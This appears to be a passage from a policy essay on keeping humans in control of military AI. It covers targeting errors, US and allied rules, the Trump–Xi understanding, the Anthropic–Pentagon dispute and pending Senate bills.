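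That greatly reduces the labor needed, but the 20 people also have far less time for each target. A strike during the US war with Iran hit a school and killed 175 people, mostly young girls. The site had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest, and the technology scholar Kevin Baker blamed outdated information in Maven for the strike. He said people had failed to update a database and others had built a system "fast enough to make that failure lethal" (quoted in O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). If he is right, a slower process would have helped only if someone had used the extra time to check a recent photograph of the site.

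Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, has long argued that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they feel no fear or anger and don't have to protect themselves. The Vincennes is a fair example of the problem he describes. But a faulty program can make the same mistake in several headquarters at once, whereas tired officers usually make different ones. Language models also learn from human writing, so they can pick up the biases that automation was supposed to remove.

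Work said in 2016 that the United States might face a competitor more willing to delegate authority to machines, and would then have to decide how to compete. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, countered this kind of reasoning in his 2018 report *Technology Roulette*, arguing that a race to field poorly understood technology makes accidents more likely for everyone, including the side that is ahead. Work's point holds where Red acts too fast for a person to respond, as it might in an attack by hundreds of drones, but that doesn't mean Blue should match Red everywhere. Blue can sometimes exploit Red's automation instead, for example by moving tankers if Red's software scatters its aircraft whenever a Blue tanker moves.

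A few people have applied these arguments to nuclear weapons. In 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated system for nuclear response, because newer missiles leave a president too little time. Jack Shanahan, the Air Force general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said that year that he strongly supported AI in defence but that nuclear command and control was the one area where he paused. Lowther and McGiffin are right that warning times are short, but submarines that can retaliate later are a safer answer. Peters (2026) takes a middle position in *AI in the nuclear fight?*. He thinks AI could help people understand how a nuclear war might escalate, but rules out letting a computer decide to use the weapons.

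### The case for limits

Shanahan also makes the argument from poor validation. In February 2026 he wrote that language models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings", least of all in fully autonomous weapons. Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the Pentagon's main project on autonomous warfare, wrote to industry in October that "urgency does not excuse imprecision" and promised that competitions, exercises and combat would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it drops (The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role*). Trials are the right response to Shanahan's objection. However, using combat as a test means that some errors will be discovered only when they kill people, and the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut the budget of its independent testing office by two-thirds.

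Opacity is a separate worry, because a system can pass its tests and still fail for reasons nobody could have seen. Arthur Holland Michel argued in a 2020 report for the UN's disarmament research institute that armed forces need to understand why a system behaves as it does, as well as predict what it will do. Defenders of AI answer that commanders have always relied on things they can't inspect, including an experienced officer's hunch, and judge them by their record. That works for software with a long record in conditions that haven't changed, but in a war with a new enemy the conditions are different and the software has no long record in them.

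Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford political scientist who worked on the 2024 escalation experiments, told Politico in 2025 that AI seemed to understand escalation but not de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter reply that a better prompt can correct much of this, though a prompt that works in a game may fail in a crisis.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody could fairly be blamed, because the programmer didn't choose the target, the commander couldn't have predicted the choice, and punishing a machine is pointless. The US government assigns responsibility by rule. Under *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed in June 2026, commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting its legal obligations. This rule establishes whom to punish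 but doesn't ensure that the officer had the time and information to prevent the mistake, so accountability depends partly on the quality of review.

People who have trained operators, such as Hawley, the psychologist who worked with Patriot crews, worry about loss of skill. An enemy might jam or hack decision-support systems, leaving staff to rely on their own judgement. The usual reply is that armed forces are right to drop old skills whenever equipment improves, but they sometimes need those skills again. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it useless, and brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Staff judgement takes longer to relearn than navigation by the stars.

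### What the rules cover

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. It applies to weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time. The Pentagon revised the text in January 2023 but left the core unchanged, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

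The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people believe it does. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the quoted phrase has never had a clear definition. The directive also doesn't cover software that suggests a target to an officer, who then sends an ordinary aircraft. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* goes a little further and says that the directive doesn't cover the use and testing of AI. That is fair for AI that only advises, but too strong for AI inside a weapon, where the 2023 text applies the Pentagon's general principles for AI.

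NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until early September 2026, to update the directive, and ordered annual reviews after that. No public replacement seems to exist yet, so outsiders can check only the 2023 text.

The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. The provision carries no penalty. It protects the steps after the president has decided, but doesn't limit what information or advice the president may get from software beforehand. The Biden administration's 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* was broader, because it promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" those decisions. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar promise that year.

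On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It covers the systems that inform leaders as well as the order to launch. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, voted against it.

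Allied policies on military AI usually cover more than the American directive but are less specific. NATO's 2021 principles, which include accountability, traceability and reliability, apply to any use of AI in defence, as does the UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The United States and dozens of other countries have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which explicitly covers decision-support systems. An early version included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the final text of November 2023 omitted it.

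| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only advises? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon, which can rewrite it | No |
| US defence authorisation act for 2025 | Law, but a statement of policy | Barely, and only for nuclear weapons |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | Binding on US national-security agencies | Yes, in general terms |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
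| UK defence rulebook (2024) | Binding inside the ministry | Yes |
| Political declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Yes |
| UN resolution (2025) | Not binding | Yes, for nuclear command systems |

The detailed rules therefore mostly cover weapons, and most of the rules that apply to advice are general principles. None of the international texts sets a minimum time for an officer to review an AI's recommendation before approving it.

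### Biden and Xi in 2024, Trump and Xi in 2026

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House reported that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official account contained the same commitment in nearly identical words. The statement was short and had no means of verification, but it publicly committed both governments on one clearly defined decision.

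The understanding of November 2026 is broader and much less clear. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, relies entirely on Bessent and quotes no Chinese official. There seems to be no Chinese statement in matching words, so outsiders can't tell whether Beijing would accept his summary. Udinmwen (2026) observed in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

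Bessent's three phrases amount to different promises. "Any military decisions" would include the choice of a supply route, while "major military actions" would exclude it and might exclude much more. In the island example, it isn't clear whether "major military actions" covers Red's coastguard inspecting ships, a cyberattack on the port records, or Blue scattering its fighters. Each of a thousand small drone strikes could count as minor. If "major" applies only to the launch of an operation, a general could approve a campaign and then let software choose every target.

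"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", because it covers even a reviewer who has only 20 seconds. Still, the understanding could be useful if officials turn it into a list of actions that both sides would leave to people, beginning with those that either side could mistake for the start of a war.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out over who should set such limits in the United States. Anthropic had signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025, and its model Claude was in use for intelligence analysis, planning and simulation. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer report that US forces used Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and on the first day of the war with Iran.

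The Pentagon wanted a contract with Anthropic that allowed "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed in late February, Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March the Pentagon cut ties and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026). Anthropic sued. In late March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law.

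In June, NSPM-11 addressed the Pentagon's main complaint. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* explains that it restricts a supplier's ability to "disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system in national-security use. A company can therefore no longer withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* still described the feud as ongoing.

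Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that AI enables a kind of surveillance that the law doesn't yet adequately address. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate how it makes operational decisions.

If both were telling the truth, the exceptions would have blocked nothing the Pentagon planned to do, and the quarrel was about future uses and who decides on them. The Pentagon has a good point about dependence, because a commander can't plan around software that its maker might switch off during an operation. Anthropic also has a good point that "lawful" is a loose limit when no US statute bans autonomous weapons and the defence secretary can rewrite the main policy on them. But contract terms are a poor substitute for law, because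 they bind one supplier, the public often can't read them, and the Pentagon can buy a different model. Calling an American company a supply-chain risk over a disagreement about terms is also a clumsy way to deal with dependence, which a second supplier would reduce.

The dispute barely involved decision support. Anthropic's exceptions didn't stop the Pentagon from using Claude to compare plans or suggest options, where a wrong answer can also lead to deaths.

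### The Autonomous Warfare Command and Senator Kelly's bills

In the same September speech, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer and an interim effort, Project Agincourt, to prepare for it. The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 (Report, *US keen to establish Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027*, 2026). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

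The command is still only a plan. The president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but the Senate would have to confirm its commander, and the special budget powers Hegseth described may need legislation. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* adds that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a similar command, with its own authority to run operational tests. Making one organisation responsible for both spreading autonomous systems and testing them risks the kind of bias that GAO found when contractors ran games about their own products.

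The same draft bill contains most of what Congress has proposed on human control. It would turn the directive's review process into law and require operator supervision, a way to stop the system, records of how it selected targets, and a database of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, the committee took most of the wording from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts from one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, so an AI could still recommend which cities or silos to hit, as long as a person decided to launch.

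O'Shaughnessy and Oyer say Kelly's amendment effectively overrides Trump's memorandum by keeping people in the "kill chain". That overstates its effect, since the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and accepts lethal autonomous weapons. Its real advantage is that a defence secretary can't rewrite a statute. Kelly voted against the whole bill, mainly over its $1.15 trillion cost and the war with Iran, but the committee approved it 18 to 9 in June.

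In September, Kelly announced another AI bill, which he presented as a benefit for American workers (O'Sullivan, 2026, *Mark Kelly announces plan for AI regulation*). A bipartisan Senate bill from October is more relevant to decision support. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors whose commercial models the Pentagon already uses (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

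None of this is law yet. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Congress as still negotiating the defence bill at the start of December. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). The rules on human control would therefore probably return, though Trump could veto them.

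### Disagreements about facts and about values

Some of these disputes are about facts that nobody has measured well. Hegseth and Shanahan could settle part of their difference by giving officers and software the same 500 possible targets with known answers and counting the errors. An exercise could compare aircraft losses under a headquarters that reviews every recommendation and one that reviews a tenth of them. Work's worry about opponents also concerns a question of fact, but the evidence is secret and each side has reasons to exaggerate its progress.

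Even perfect data would leave other disputes unresolved. Suppose trials showed that software picks the wrong building in 2% of cases and officers do so in 4%. Arkin could reasonably say that continuing to use officers would kill more innocent people. Sparrow could accept the figures and still hold that somebody must be answerable for each death. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require human authorisation for autonomous weapons to kill, and she says in its summary that some decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide" (CBS News' *Slotkin proposes legislation to limit Defense Department's use of AI*). Better test results could change the judgment that a decision is too risky, but probably not the judgment that it is too consequential.

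Trials can measure the error rates *m* and *h* in the earlier formula, but a person has to choose *C*, how bad a mistake would be, because computation can't determine it. Officials often hide this choice inside a technical setting. When an engineer sets a targeting program to report anything above 80% confidence, he has also decided how many wrong names are acceptable. A commander or a minister should make that decision in writing before the program runs.

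Asking supporters and opponents of automation what results would change their minds helps show whether their positions rest on accuracy. An official who would keep people in charge of supply trucks even if those people made twice as many errors as the software has some other reason for that position. So does an official who would hand targeting over to software before seeing any trials.
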